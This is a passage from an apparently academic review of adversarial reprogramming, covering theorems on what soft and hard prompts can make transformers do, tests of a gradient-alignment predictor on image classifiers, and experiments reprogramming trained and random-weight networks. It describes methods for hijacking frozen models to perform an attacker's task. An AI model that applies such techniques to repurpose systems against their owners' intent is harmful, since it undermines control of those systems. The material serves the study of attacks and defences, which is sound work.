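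The division by n matters for reprogramming because each additional text that one perturbation has to steer to an arbitrary target uses up some of the control. If the rule held far beyond the eight simultaneous texts that Fort tested, a perturbation to one token's activations with κ = 128, applied to 1,000 texts, could force a single token in only about one text out of eight. A program has to handle an unlimited number of inputs, so it can't work by forcing each answer.

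### Transformers built to be prompted

In a transformer language model, a soft prompt acts as a program. It consists of trained vectors placed before the input, while a hard prompt consists of ordinary tokens and a prefix adds trained vectors inside the attention layers. In an attention layer, each token's new vector is a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens it can see, with larger weights for tokens that match it better. A prompt adds terms to these averages.

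The claim that a prompt can make a transformer do a new task may mean that a suitable prompt exists, that a search will find it, or that a prompt found on a set of examples also works on new inputs. Most theorems concern whether a suitable prompt exists, and many of them apply to a network chosen for the proof.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves the basic positive result. For any permitted error and any limit on how steeply a function may change, there is a transformer that can approximate every function obeying the limit to within that error, given the right soft prompt for each. Only the prompt changes between functions, as reprogramming requires. However, *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) points out that this proof and several that followed it construct artificial networks, with weights designed to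 make prompting work.

Later results require fewer attention heads or fewer prompt tokens. According to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a transformer with a prefix and only one attention head can approximate any continuous function if its depth grows in proportion to the sequence length. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) reduces the number of prompt tokens, using an eight-layer transformer whose first layer has a specially designed function in place of the usual nonlinearity.

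The broadest claim is that prompting is Turing complete, meaning that the right prompt can make a transformer carry out any computation that a computer can. Qiu and colleagues proved this in 2025. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that the proof uses a transformer constructed to be Turing complete. The proof therefore shows that the transformer design allows such behaviour, but not that training on text produces weights with the same property.

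The prompts in such proofs can also be too large to use. Meyer and colleagues calculated the prompt size that one theorem about memorising a data set requires for two input-output pairs. With a generous error tolerance and the vector size of BERT, an ordinary language model, the prompt would need more than 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰ values.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, drop the purpose-built weights. They prove that a single attention layer with random weights can approximate any function of a certain smoothness on a bounded, curved surface of inputs, given the right soft prompt. Their construction makes the layer imitate a classical statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which predicts the answer for a new input x by averaging known answers and giving more weight to those whose inputs xᵢ are close to x. The weight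 is

exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

where h sets how close counts as close. Multiplying out the square gives a term in x alone, which cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to 1, a term in xᵢ alone, and a product of x and xᵢ. Attention also computes its weights from exponentials of products, so Hsu and Lai can find the prompt by solving linear equations that make the two sets of exponents agree.

The prompt in this construction is in effect a table of examples, and the network only looks things up in it. The number of prompt vectors, their size and the width of the network trade off against each other. The network in the proof is not trained, so the theorem has little bearing on reprogramming a trained network with a short prompt, which aims to reuse what the network learned.

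### Limits that hold for ordinary transformers

Other theorems take the network as given, and the simplest of these use a counting argument. With a vocabulary of T tokens, there are Tᴸ possible answers of length L and far fewer prompts of a much shorter length, so there are some answers that no short prompt can produce. Yu and colleagues prove this for any transformer and any query.

Soft prompts need a different count, because there are infinitely many of them. Meyer and colleagues use the fact that nearby prompts have nearly the same effect. Let Λ be the largest factor by which the transformer can magnify a difference between inputs, r the largest length of an input or output vector, and ε the permitted error. A prompt of p vectors, each with d values, then offers at most about (3Λr/ε)^(dp) choices that differ noticeably in effect. The answers to k queries, each m vectors long, can differ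 noticeably in at least (r/3ε)^(dmk) ways. Once the answers outnumber the prompts, most lists of answers are out of reach, which happens when k exceeds

(p/m) · log(3Λr/ε) / log(r/3ε)

Suppose ε = r/30, each answer is one vector long and the prompt has 100 vectors. The limit is then about 295 queries with Λ = 10 and about 495 with Λ = 1,000. The number of arbitrary answers that a prompt can store grows at most in proportion to its length, and making the network 100 times more sensitive raises the limit by only about two-thirds.

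This bound holds for both trained and untrained weights, and for the masked attention of language models, where later tokens can't affect earlier ones. It applies to answers with no pattern, like those Fort's attacks target. The answers for a task that the network can already almost do may well be among the small share that some input can produce.

Meyer and colleagues also prove a limit that no prompt, however long, can exceed. They connect it to the observation that language models get worse with very long inputs. But the number of queries at which the limit takes effect grows roughly like (2Λr)^d, and with BERT's d of 768 that is above 10²³⁰ even if 2Λr is only 2. The limit can therefore hardly explain anything people see in practice.

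A single attention layer is much more restricted, for a reason similar to the argument about linear models. Suppose the layer has one attention head and two inputs end in the same token. The new vector for that token is a weighted average of a vector u, which depends only on the prompt and the shared token, and a vector that depends only on the input. So u is the same for both inputs, but each input requires u to lie on a different line for its answer to be right. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two lines almost never meet, so for most pairs of answers no prompt of any length gets both right.

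*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* proved a version of this under several assumptions, including full-rank weight matrices. Meyer and colleagues call that assumption especially strong, because the matrices in networks with many heads usually have low rank. They prove a broader result for several heads, which requires the vector size to be large compared with the square of the number of heads and the weights after the attention step to be small. BERT meets the size condition with 768-value vectors and 12 heads, but it has 12 layers and the theorem covers only one.

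A longer prompt does not always give more control. Yu and colleagues prove that for any transformer, a hard prompt that is sufficiently long compared with the answer produces nearly the same result for every query of the same length with the same last token. Because attention averages over everything the model has read, the query's share of the average shrinks as the prompt grows. The program (5, 5) in the two-unit network failed in a similar way, by swamping the difference between the inputs.

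In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) derive limits on what a prompt can do from the network's training instead of its size. They treat a trained network as a Bayesian predictor that starts with the range of tasks in its training data and uses the prompt as evidence about which one it faces. Suppose the network was trained only on tosses of coins with unknown bias. A prompt full of heads will make it expect heads, but no sequence of tosses will make it expect heads and tails to alternate, because no coin in its training behaved that way. Changing the weights can remove this limit. The argument is exact only for an ideal predictor that receives ordinary observations, so it may not apply to soft prompts, which need not correspond to any sequence of tokens.

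### Whether a search can find the input

Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any hard prompt of reasonable length solves a given task on a given transformer is NP-complete, even when the task is a single query with a single answer. Anyone can check a proposed prompt quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The proof encodes logic puzzles in transformers built for the purpose, so it concerns the worst case, and it applies to discrete tokens. An attacker who designs a picture frame or a soft prompt can follow gradients, and the high accuracy on MNIST shows that this often works.

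Gradient training can also fail to find a good prompt for a random transformer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses trained prefixes to test what information GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, contains. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the prefixes did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Hsu and Lai's proof for one random transformer is therefore weak grounds for expecting ordinary training to find a good prompt for another. The two results are consistent, because Hsu and Lai's network has one layer and their prompts come from solving equations.

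### Whether the input works on new examples

Fort's multi-attacks had no new examples to get right, since he chose the labels at random. A useful program has to work on images that the search never used. Yu and colleagues give a general bound for hard prompts. With probability 1 − δ, for every prompt of at most L tokens, the share of cases that it solves among N random examples differs from the share it solves in the whole population by at most

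(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N

This bound holds for any transformer and any population of tasks, but the guarantee is weak. With T = 50,000, 20 prompt tokens, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, it permits a difference of 43 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 would take more than 700,000 examples. Yu and colleagues show that the dependence on N and L cannot be improved in general. They construct a transformer and a population in which a long enough prompt fits its examples and fails on nearly everything else. Ordinary prompts on ordinary models may generalise far better than the bound guarantees.

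Frames on image classifiers generalise better than their size suggests. Inception V3's frame for MNIST has more than four free values for each of the 60,000 training digits, yet it works almost as well on the test digits. Fort's measurements give a rough estimate of how many labels such a frame could memorise. His perturbation of 150,528 values steered 160 images, each to one of 1,000 labels. Each label is worth about 10 bits, so the perturbation fixed about 1,600 bits, or one for every 94 values. At that rate, the frame's 265,851 values could force about 850 arbitrary choices among ten digits. The 160 images were not the maximum and the networks differ, but even ten times that capacity would cover only about a seventh of the training set. The frame can't have memorised the digits, so it must have made the network respond to something the digits of each class have in common.

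## Gradient alignment as a predictor of success

One frame can work for thousands of images only if a pixel change that helps one image tends to help the others. Zheng and colleagues (*Information Sciences*, 2023) based a measure on this condition and tested whether it separates successful reprogramming from failures.

### The loss as a linear function of the program

Let ℓᵢ be the loss on the new task's training image i before there is any program, and let gᵢ be that image's input gradient over the values that the program may change. A small program δ changes the loss on image i by about δ·gᵢ. Averaging over the images gives

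L(δ) ≈ (average of ℓᵢ) + δ·g

where g is the average of the gᵢ. An attacker who has fixed the output mapping can only affect δ·g. With program values between −1 and 1, the best program again opposes the sign of g everywhere, which in symbols is δ* = −sign(g), and it lowers the loss by ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in g. With g = (0.3, −0.2, 0.1), for example, the best program is (−1, +1, −1) and the loss falls by 0.6.

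The argument also works for other limits on the program. If its Euclidean length is at most ε, the best program points along −g and lowers the loss by ε times the Euclidean length of g. If the absolute values of its entries sum to at most ε, the best program puts all of ε on the entry with the steepest average gradient.

The formula can be badly wrong for large programs, though, including those with values up to ±1. If ‖g‖₁ exceeds the starting loss, which it can, the formula predicts a negative loss, which is impossible. The formula is more reliable for short steps, and Zheng and colleagues search for programs by taking many of them. They compute g on a batch of 50 images, move every program value by 0.005 against the sign of its gradient, clip the result to the allowed range, and repeat with new gradients. They take 10,000 steps in 100 passes through 5,000 images.

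### What the alignment measure measures

The size of g depends on how large the individual gradients are and on how well they agree. Zheng and colleagues isolate the agreement with the ratio

r = ‖g‖₁ / (average of ‖gᵢ‖₁)

By the same derivation, ‖gᵢ‖₁ is how far the loss on image i would fall if that image had its own program. So r is the share of the achievable improvement that remains when all images must share one program. It lies between 0 and 1, and the paper reports it as a percentage.

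Averaging cancels nothing, and r is 1, exactly when no coordinate is positive in one image's gradient and negative in another's. The paper incorrectly claims that orthogonal gradients are enough. Its example, (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), does give an r of 1, because the two gradients are nonzero in different coordinates. Their average is (0.5, 0, 0.5), whose absolute values add up to 1, the same as for each gradient. But (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also orthogonal, and their average is (1, 0). Its absolute values add up to 1, while those of each gradient add up to 2, so r is 0.5.

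Independent random gradients in a high-dimensional space are poorly aligned by this measure, although Zheng and colleagues suggest they are likely to be well aligned. If the entries are independent and normally distributed around zero, averaging n of them shrinks their typical size by a factor of √n, so r is about 1/√n whatever the number of dimensions. That is 14% for 50 images and 1.4% for 5,000. A larger input makes ‖g‖₁ larger because there are more terms to add, but it doesn't make unrelated gradients better aligned.

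The measure also leaves out the size of the gradients. The predicted fall in loss is r multiplied by their average size, so a network with well-aligned but tiny gradients should still be hard to reprogram.

### Fourteen tasks

Zheng and colleagues used the image classifiers AlexNet and EfficientNet, and a small convolutional network called CWNet. The images came from ImageNet, CIFAR-10, MNIST and HCL2000, a collection of handwritten Chinese characters from which they took the ten digits. They trained some of the networks on either the MNIST or the HCL2000 digits to reprogram them for the other set, and left some with random weights.

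They paired labels in the same fixed order as Elsayed and colleagues. For the ImageNet networks, they also discarded the 990 unpaired outputs and took the highest score among the remaining ten, so a program had fewer wrong answers to suppress.

In the table, "start" and "end" are the values of r at the beginning and end of the search for a program. The table omits one of the fourteen tasks, EfficientNet from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, for which r started at 13.5% and ended at 10.5%.

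| Original task | New task | Network | Accuracy without program | Reprogramming accuracy | r, start | r, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | EfficientNet | 5.3% | 98.1% | 18.4% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | AlexNet | 2.5% | 97.2% | 19.3% | 19.4% |
| ImageNet | MNIST | EfficientNet | 14.3% | 90.6% | 17.5% | 20.3% |
| ImageNet | MNIST | AlexNet | 11.6% | 90.1% | 29.0% | 18.8% |
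| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 9.3% | 46.0% | 13.6% | 11.3% |
| MNIST | Chinese digits | AlexNet | 12.8% | 49.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% |
| MNIST | Chinese digits | CWNet | 9.5% | 45.3% | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | AlexNet | 9.9% | 21.8% | 92.1% | 5.3% |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | CWNet | 9.9% | 19.1% | 92.8% | 4.8% |
| None (random weights) | MNIST | AlexNet | 11.8% | 20.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
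| None (random weights) | Chinese digits | AlexNet | 9.0% | 28.7% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| None (random weights) | MNIST | EfficientNet | 11.8% | 11.8% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| None (random weights) | Chinese digits | EfficientNet | 9.0% | 9.0% | 6.9% | 5.7% |

Zheng and colleagues wrote the paper after they failed to reprogram CWNet, a network that reads Chinese digits, to read Arabic ones. They had expected this to be easy because both tasks are digit recognition, but tuning did not help. Reprogrammed ImageNet networks, which had not been trained specifically on digits, got 90% or more on both kinds of digits.

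Accuracy without a program does not predict whether reprogramming will succeed. It is near the 10% expected from guessing in almost every case, and the two most successful tasks started with the lowest accuracies in the table, 5.3% and 2.5%. Zheng and colleagues explain that without a program the new images are mostly padding, so the network tends to give them all the same label or one of a few. For the same reason, they think a better one-to-one mapping would not fix the failures, since it could help with at most three of the ten classes.

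But the starting accuracies only range from 2.5% to 14.3%, so the results show that reprogramming can succeed from a low starting accuracy but are little evidence of whether a high one would help.

### Alignment before and after the search

At the end of the search, r and reprogramming accuracy have a correlation of 0.98 across the fourteen tasks (p < 10⁻⁸), but at the start they have no significant correlation. Zheng and colleagues attribute the lack of correlation at the start mostly to the two networks trained on Chinese digits, which had by far the highest starting alignment, about 92%, and failed anyway.

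The measure fits the rest of the table better. Without those two networks, the correlation between starting r and accuracy is 0.87 over the other eleven tasks listed. The four successes started at 17.5% or more, the partial successes between 13.6% and 16.4%, and the untrained networks below 7%. But using this ordering to predict success would require a way to recognise the two exceptions beforehand. The ordering also depends heavily on the untrained networks, and Englert and Lazić later reached over 90% on MNIST with a random EfficientNet by initialising its normalisation layers differently.

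Englert and Lazić also raised the main objection to the measure. They call the correlation with the final r unsurprising and say it is unclear how anyone could use it to predict success. Computing the final r requires a finished program, and an experimenter who has one can measure its accuracy directly on held-out images. The literature on choosing networks for transfer learning sets a stricter standard. According to *Which Model to Transfer?* (2024), a useful score has to correlate highly with the accuracy that training will later reach. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025) separates scores computed before training, which must take little compute, from scores that use gradients or weights during training. The final r fits neither category because it is available only after training.

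The final r is also a strange quantity to correlate with success. If the search reached a minimum with every program value strictly between −1 and 1, the average gradient there would be zero, so r would be zero however good the program was. A high final r means the average gradient is not zero, which can happen when program values are stuck at the limits or when the search stopped early.

A third possibility is that success itself raises r, though this is an inference from the formula that Zheng and colleagues did not test. Images that a program classifies correctly and confidently have almost no loss or gradient, so the few images still misclassified dominate the average. If m images account for all the gradient and their gradients are unrelated, r is about 1/√m, which is 5% for 400 images and 20% for 25. Real gradients are not unrelated, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a program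 that gets more images right could end with a higher r in this way even if alignment did not cause its success.

Zheng and colleagues also recorded r for runs with smaller programs, and these show that runs with nearly the same r can reach very different accuracies, even when r is measured at the end of training. An ImageNet-trained AlexNet classifying MNIST through a program 128 pixels wide ended with an r of 11.4% and an accuracy of 84.6%. The same network on CIFAR-10, with a full-size program, ended with an r of 11.3% and an accuracy of 46.0%. Under the first-order account, program size can't explain the difference, because the more accurate run had about a third as many free values. CIFAR-10 photographs are harder to classify than digits, and r doesn't measure the difficulty of the new task.

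### How a failing network can have high alignment

A linear classifier helps show what may have happened with the two exceptions. A program only adds a constant to each of the classifier's scores, so it cannot make the classifier perform a new task, even when the gradients are aligned.

Let the scores be Wx + b, where W has one row of weights for each label, and let the classifier turn the scores into probabilities in the usual way. For image i, write pᵢ for the list of predicted probabilities and yᵢ for a list with 1 at the correct mapped label and 0 elsewhere. Differentiating the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability gives pᵢ − yᵢ with respect to the scores, and the chain rule carries this back to the input:

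gᵢ = Wᵀ(pᵢ − yᵢ)

Every image has the same W, so averaging gives

g = Wᵀ(p̄ − q)

where p̄ is the mean predicted probability of each label and q is the share of images that really have each label. The formula contains no information about which image received which prediction. If the classifier predicts every label in the right proportion but gives the labels to the wrong images, g is zero and the first-order account sees nothing to improve.

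At the other extreme, suppose there are ten equally common classes and the classifier confidently puts every image in class 1. Then p̄ − q is 0.9 for class 1 and −0.1 for each of the others, so g is w₁ − w̄, the weights for class 1 minus the average weights of all ten classes. The individual gradients agree well because an image whose correct class is k has the gradient w₁ − w_k, so nine tenths of the gradients share the term w₁. The remaining tenth of the images, those in class 1, have almost no gradient because their loss is already near zero.

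If the rows of W are independent random numbers of similar size, r is about 75%. If w₁ is larger than the other rows, r is closer to 100%. Following −sign(g) then lowers the score of class 1 relative to the rest, and the loss falls steeply. Once the average predictions match the true proportions, g and r both go to zero. By then the classifier no longer gives every input the same answer, but it still can't do the new task.

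The two networks trained on Chinese digits followed the same pattern. Their r fell from 92% to about 5%, and their final accuracy was 19% to 22%. A plausible inference is that they put nearly every padded MNIST image in the same class, and that the high starting alignment reflected this shared mistake. Zheng and colleagues come close to this inference when they say that gradients computed before the search are not very informative because the images fall into so few classes.

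Networks in other tasks also gave most images the same few labels, but their starting r was only 14% to 29%. For this explanation to hold, the collapse must have been more complete, or the gradients more uniform, in the two exceptions. Image size might explain the difference. MNIST digits are 28 pixels wide and the Chinese characters 64, so a network trained on the characters may have treated every MNIST image as nearly blank. This is a guess, and measuring p̄ for the two networks would test it.

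In a deep network, each image has its own matrix Jᵢ in place of W, which records how much each score changes with each input value. The average gradient then splits exactly into two parts:

g = J̄ᵀ(p̄ − q) + average of (Jᵢ − J̄)ᵀ(pᵢ − yᵢ)

Here J̄ is the average of the Jᵢ. A linear classifier has only the part with p̄ − q, which reflects shifts in the scores that are the same for every image. The part with Jᵢ − J̄ is large only if the program can change different images' scores in different ways, and in directions that correct their errors, as counting squares or reading digits requires.

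Zheng and colleagues' r mixes the two parts. A version computed from Jᵢ − J̄ alone should be low for a network that gives every image the same answer, so it might avoid the false alarms at 92%. It would still be a first-order quantity measured at the starting point, and only an experiment could show whether it predicts accuracy.

### Predictors measured before optimisation

Tsao, Hsiung and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Visual Prompting Outperform Linear Probing for Vision-Language Models?*, used the first-order idea to estimate whether a program with a trained output layer would beat a linear probe on a given data set. Instead of training the program, they approximated it with the sign of the average gradient on about 1,000 images. This is the same rule as δ*, except that their pixel values run from 0 to 1.

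They then scored the network's features with LogME, which estimates how probable the correct labels are under a linear layer placed on those features, averaged over the layer's possible weights. They subtracted the probe's score from the stand-in program's score. If the difference is positive, the program should outperform the probe.

Tsao and colleagues tried this on twelve data sets and five networks. The table shows, for each stand-in they tried, the number of data sets for which the sign of the difference was right.

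| Stand-in program | ResNet-18 | ResNeXt | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | CLIP | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 32 |
| Random noise | 7 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 44 |
| Sign of the gradient | 7 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 46 |
| Trained for 5 rounds on about 1,000 images | 7 | 7 | 11 | 11 | 9 | 45 |
| Fully trained | 9 | 10 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 48 |

On a data set of satellite photographs with CLIP, the gradient version took 27 seconds, compared with 2,370 seconds for training the probe. The gradient rule got 46 answers right, clearly more than the 32 without a stand-in, but random noise, which uses no gradients, got 44. Most of the predictive power evidently comes from comparing the features with and without some disturbance around the image, and hardly any from knowing which direction lowers the loss.

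The prediction is also narrower than the one Zheng and colleagues wanted to make. It concerns whether a program beats a probe on the same network, so the score can be positive even when both methods do badly. On CLIP, for instance, the program beats the probe at classifying satellite images by land use, but its accuracy is 41.5%, against 36.3% for the probe.

Zheng and colleagues had hoped that their analysis would lead to guidelines for picking networks that are easy to repurpose. Tsao and colleagues found that their own score could not reliably rank networks this way. Two of the five networks, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, are very sensitive to the exact program. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to programs already trained for street-view digits sharply reduced accuracy on both. A rough stand-in for the program is therefore a poor guide to what a precise one could do, and the scores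 of both networks came out too low.

Another approach measures how much information about the new task the frozen network's outputs already contain. *Learning Optimal Prompt Ensemble for Multi-source Visual Prompt Transfer* (2025) suggests adapting existing scores of this kind, including LogME and LEEP, to judge how well prompts will transfer. Li and colleagues measure this more directly. In their single pass through the training images, they record the average output for each new class and how the outputs vary together within classes, then solve for the linear mapping that best separates the classes. The accuracy of that mapping is a measure like Zheng and colleagues' accuracy without a program, but it avoids their arbitrary mapping, which was part of the reason their accuracy was near 10%.

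Li and colleagues then used validation images to decide whether to keep this mapping as it was or train the program for up to 20 rounds. With a ResNet-18 and a program laid over the whole image, they kept the untrained program in 78.6% of runs. Training helped most on street-view digits, where it raised accuracy from 60.6% to 84.7%, and on traffic signs, from 75.9% to 84.5%.

A low starting accuracy is not enough to identify such cases. In the same setting, accuracy on a data set of car models started at 37.8% and rose 0.8 points when the program was trained, while accuracy on a data set of scenes started at 52.0% and did not improve. Both had more room to improve than the street-view digits. Longer training might have helped, but when Cai and colleagues trained a program together with an output layer for 200 rounds, they reached only 30.7% on the cars and 32.9% on the scenes. The unprogrammed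 network's outputs indicate how much is readable without a program, but how much a program could add to that differed between the cars and the digits.

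## Networks with random weights

A random network has the same architecture as a trained one, but its weights still have their initial random values. If reprogramming reuses what a network learned in training, a random network should resist it, and most of the early experiments suggested that it does.

### Early failures

Elsayed and colleagues repeated their MNIST experiment on the same six image classifiers with random weights, and reprogramming worked badly on five of them. Accuracy was 45.4% for Inception V3, 18.6% for Inception V4, 17.6% for ResNet V2 101, 11.4% for Inception-ResNet V2 and 10.3% for ResNet V2 152. All five had scored above 95% with trained weights. The searches on the random networks ran for 60,000 or 100,000 steps, at least as long as the 60,000 steps on the trained ones.

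ResNet V2 50, however, reached 93.3% with random weights, less than two percentage points below its score with trained weights. So a network can be reprogrammed to classify digits even if it hasn't learned any features.

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the original task matters for reprogramming. The result surprised them because other research had found rich structure in random networks. They suggested that the random weights might simply be badly scaled and the trained ones better conditioned.

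The three ResNets fit that guess, though three networks are too few to confirm it. The number in each network's name is its depth in layers, and accuracy fell from 93.3% to 17.6% to 10.3% as the depth rose from 50 to 101 to 152. Scaling errors compound with depth. If every layer made its signals 10% larger, for example, they would be about 117 times as large after 50 layers and about 2 million times as large after 152.

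Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, ran a similar comparison on text. The program is a trained table, because text consists of separate tokens and an attacker can't add a pattern to it as they would to an image. The table replaces each token with one from the frozen network's own vocabulary, and the choice depends on the five tokens around that position. The output mapping pairs labels one to one.

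They reprogrammed a convolutional network (CNN) and two kinds of recurrent network, which read a text token by token: an LSTM, and a Bi-LSTM that reads in both directions. The new tasks were to sort surnames into five languages of origin, questions into six types, and Arabic tweets into positive and negative. The table shows reprogramming accuracy in per cent when the attacker uses the weights. For a random network, the original task determines only the vocabulary and the number of labels.

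| Original task (vocabulary) | New task | LSTM, trained | LSTM, random | Bi-LSTM, trained | Bi-LSTM, random | CNN, trained | CNN, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types (1,205 words) | Surnames | 97.0 | 44.3 | 99.7 | 63.1 | 99.2 | 93.1 |
| Surnames, 18 languages (90 characters) | Question types | 95.2 | 28.2 | 97.2 | 80.0 | 97.6 | 33.5 |
| Surnames, 18 languages (90 characters) | Arabic tweets | 84.8 | 51.5 | 84.3 | 69.3 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
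| Question types (1,205 words) | Arabic tweets | 87.5 | 50.0 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 87.3 | 76.3 |
| Film reviews (10,000 words) | Arabic tweets | 88.3 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 87.0 | 84.3 |

Trained networks do better than random ones in every row, but the gap ranges from under three points to more than 60. On the tweets, the random Bi-LSTM and the random CNN improve as the vocabulary grows, and with 10,000 words they nearly match the trained networks. A plausible reason is that a larger vocabulary gives the program more random word vectors to choose from. The random LSTM stays at chance at every vocabulary size.

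To check that the program relies on the frozen network, Neekhara and colleagues also trained a one-layer CNN directly on each new task. It scored 71.5% on surnames, 83.8% on questions and 74.8% on tweets, below every reprogrammed network with trained weights. They took this as evidence that the program exploits learned features. But four of the fifteen random networks also beat the one-layer CNN, so a frozen network that has learned nothing can provide some of the advantage. Like Elsayed and colleagues, they did not rule out that bad scaling had made the search harder on the random networks.

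### Proof that good programs exist for some random networks

Englert and Lazić, who also prove that training can make some networks impossible to reprogram, showed in theory that a random network can have an excellent program. Their network has k ReLU units and d input values, and its output is

N(x) = Σ_j a_j ReLU(w_j·x)

Each entry of each weight vector w_j comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Each output weight a_j is +1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability.

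The new task is a simplified version of MNIST, where most pixels are almost fully black or white. It has two classes, built from a pattern φ whose d entries are all +1/√d or −1/√d. Geometrically, φ is a corner of a d-dimensional cube, and its length is 1. To generate an example:

1. Choose the class y, which is +1 or −1, by a fair coin toss.
2. Take yφ and scale it to length ρ.
3. Flip the sign of each entry independently with probability ½ − τ.

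The number ρ measures how strong the image is, and τ measures how easy the task is. If τ is ½, every example is an exact copy of φ or −φ. If τ is 0.1, the procedure flips 40% of the entries, and as τ approaches 0 the examples become pure noise. The reprogrammed network classifies an example correctly when the sign of N(x + p) matches y.

A unit is unhelpful if a_j and w_j·φ have opposite signs. The program p gives each of the m unhelpful units a bias of −√(d/m) and leaves the bias of the helpful units at 0. This is possible because k is at most d.

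The helpful units do the classifying. Those with a positive a_j point towards φ, and those with a negative a_j point away from it. An example of class +1 leans slightly towards φ, so on average it excites the positive group a little more than the negative group, and the output is positive. For class −1, the reverse happens. Averaged over the random weights, the helpful units' total contribution is proportional to φ·x, the quantity that separates the two classes.

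This can go wrong if the unhelpful units switch on. For an example of length ρ, w_j·x has a standard deviation of ρ/√d, and an unhelpful unit stays off unless w_j·x exceeds √(d/m). Since m is at most k, that threshold is at least √(d/k), so nearly all the unhelpful units stay off if

ρ/√d is well below √(d/k)

Suppose every input value is +1 or −1, so that ρ is √d and the left side is 1. A network with 150,528 inputs (a 224 × 224 colour image) and 1,000 units has about 500 unhelpful units, each with a threshold about 17 standard deviations away. If the network had as many units as inputs, the threshold would be only 1.4 standard deviations away, and about 8% of the unhelpful units would respond to any given example.

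It can also go wrong if the helpful units are too few. A typical example overlaps with φ by only about 2τ of its length, so each unit's response depends mostly on noise. When k units add up their responses, the useful part of the total grows in proportion to k and the noise only in proportion to √k. The useful part wins if

τ√k is well above 1

When the unhelpful units are off, the ratio of useful signal to noise is about 0.8τ√k. With τ = 0.1, the ratio is 2.5 for 1,000 units, which gives the correct sign about 99% of the time, and 8 for 10,000 units.

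The proof arrives at the same conditions. With high probability, y·N(x + p), which is positive when the network is right, is greater than

ρ√(k/d) · (C₂τ − C₃ exp(−d²/2kρ²) − C₄/√k − C₅/√d)

where C₂ and C₃ are fixed positive constants and C₄ and C₅ depend on how high the probability has to be. The exponential term comes from unhelpful units that switch on, and it becomes negligible when ρ is well below d/√k, which is the condition on ρ rearranged. The term C₄/√k is the noise left after averaging, and τ outweighs it when τ√k is large. The last term reflects chance variation in how far each example leans towards φ, and it is no worse than the noise term in its dependence on size, because k is at most d.

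Englert and Lazić prove that if ρ grows more slowly than d/√k and 1/τ more slowly than √k, with each quantity growing as a power of d, then the accuracy, averaged over the random weights, approaches 100% as d grows. They prove a similar result for two overlapping clouds of normally distributed points. They also point out that a wider network can handle a harder task, but a narrower one tolerates stronger images.

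The restriction on strong images comes from this program's size. When k is much smaller than d, the program's length is about √d, so its values are typically about 1 in size, like those of an ordinary image. A program several times larger could push the unhelpful units further below their thresholds while leaving the helpful ones at 0.

The theorem covers only networks with two layers and tasks with two classes. It guarantees only that a program exists, and the proof constructs one by solving equations with full knowledge of the weights and of φ. Englert and Lazić leave it to future work to show that gradient methods would find one. The limit on width also excludes ordinary image classifiers. For example, the first layer of a ResNet-50 has 802,816 units (64 at each of 112 × 112 positions) for 150,528 inputs. The task is also easy, because a linear classifier with φ as its weights would do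 equally well, and the designer of the program already knows φ.

### Setting the normalisation layers

The experiments in the same paper use deep networks and ordinary gradient descent. They focus on batch normalisation layers, which all the tested designs contain. During training, such a layer shifts and rescales its inputs to have mean 0 and variance 1 across a batch of examples. It also keeps a running record of the batch means and variances, which it uses for normalisation after training. By default, this record starts at mean 0 and variance 1, so using it in an untrained network leaves the inputs unchanged, as if the network had no normalisation.

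Englert and Lazić filled in the record by sending one batch of 50 random-noise images through each random network. They then froze everything, including the record, and searched for a program by making 20 passes through the MNIST training digits. The first ten of the network's 1,000 labels stood for the ten digits. The researchers repeated each experiment five times with new random weights and reported the average.

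They combined digits with programs in two ways. One was a frame around a digit, as in the original attack, with the digit scaled to a fraction r of the image's width. The other was to enlarge the digit to the full size of the program and blend the two:

combined image = v × digit + (1 − v) × program

With v ≈ 0.046, the digit is only faintly visible.

The table compares their accuracy on MNIST, in per cent, with the results of Elsayed and colleagues, shown in the first two columns of figures. The frames in the third column have r ≈ 0.1, close to the proportions of the original attack.

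| Network | Trained, frame | Random, frame | Random with normalisation set, frame | Random with normalisation set, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | – | – | 88.5 | 91.8 |
| ResNet-50 | – | – | 67.2 | 91.1 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6 | 17.6 | 78.3 | 90.9 |
| Inception V3 | 97.5 | 45.4 | 77.3 | 90.2 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0 | 93.3 | 77.1 | 88.8 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3 | 10.3 | 33.6 | 72.0 |

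With blending, five of the six random networks come within about eight points of the trained ones. But this result reflects changes in both normalisation and how the program is combined with the image, so it overstates the effect of normalisation alone.

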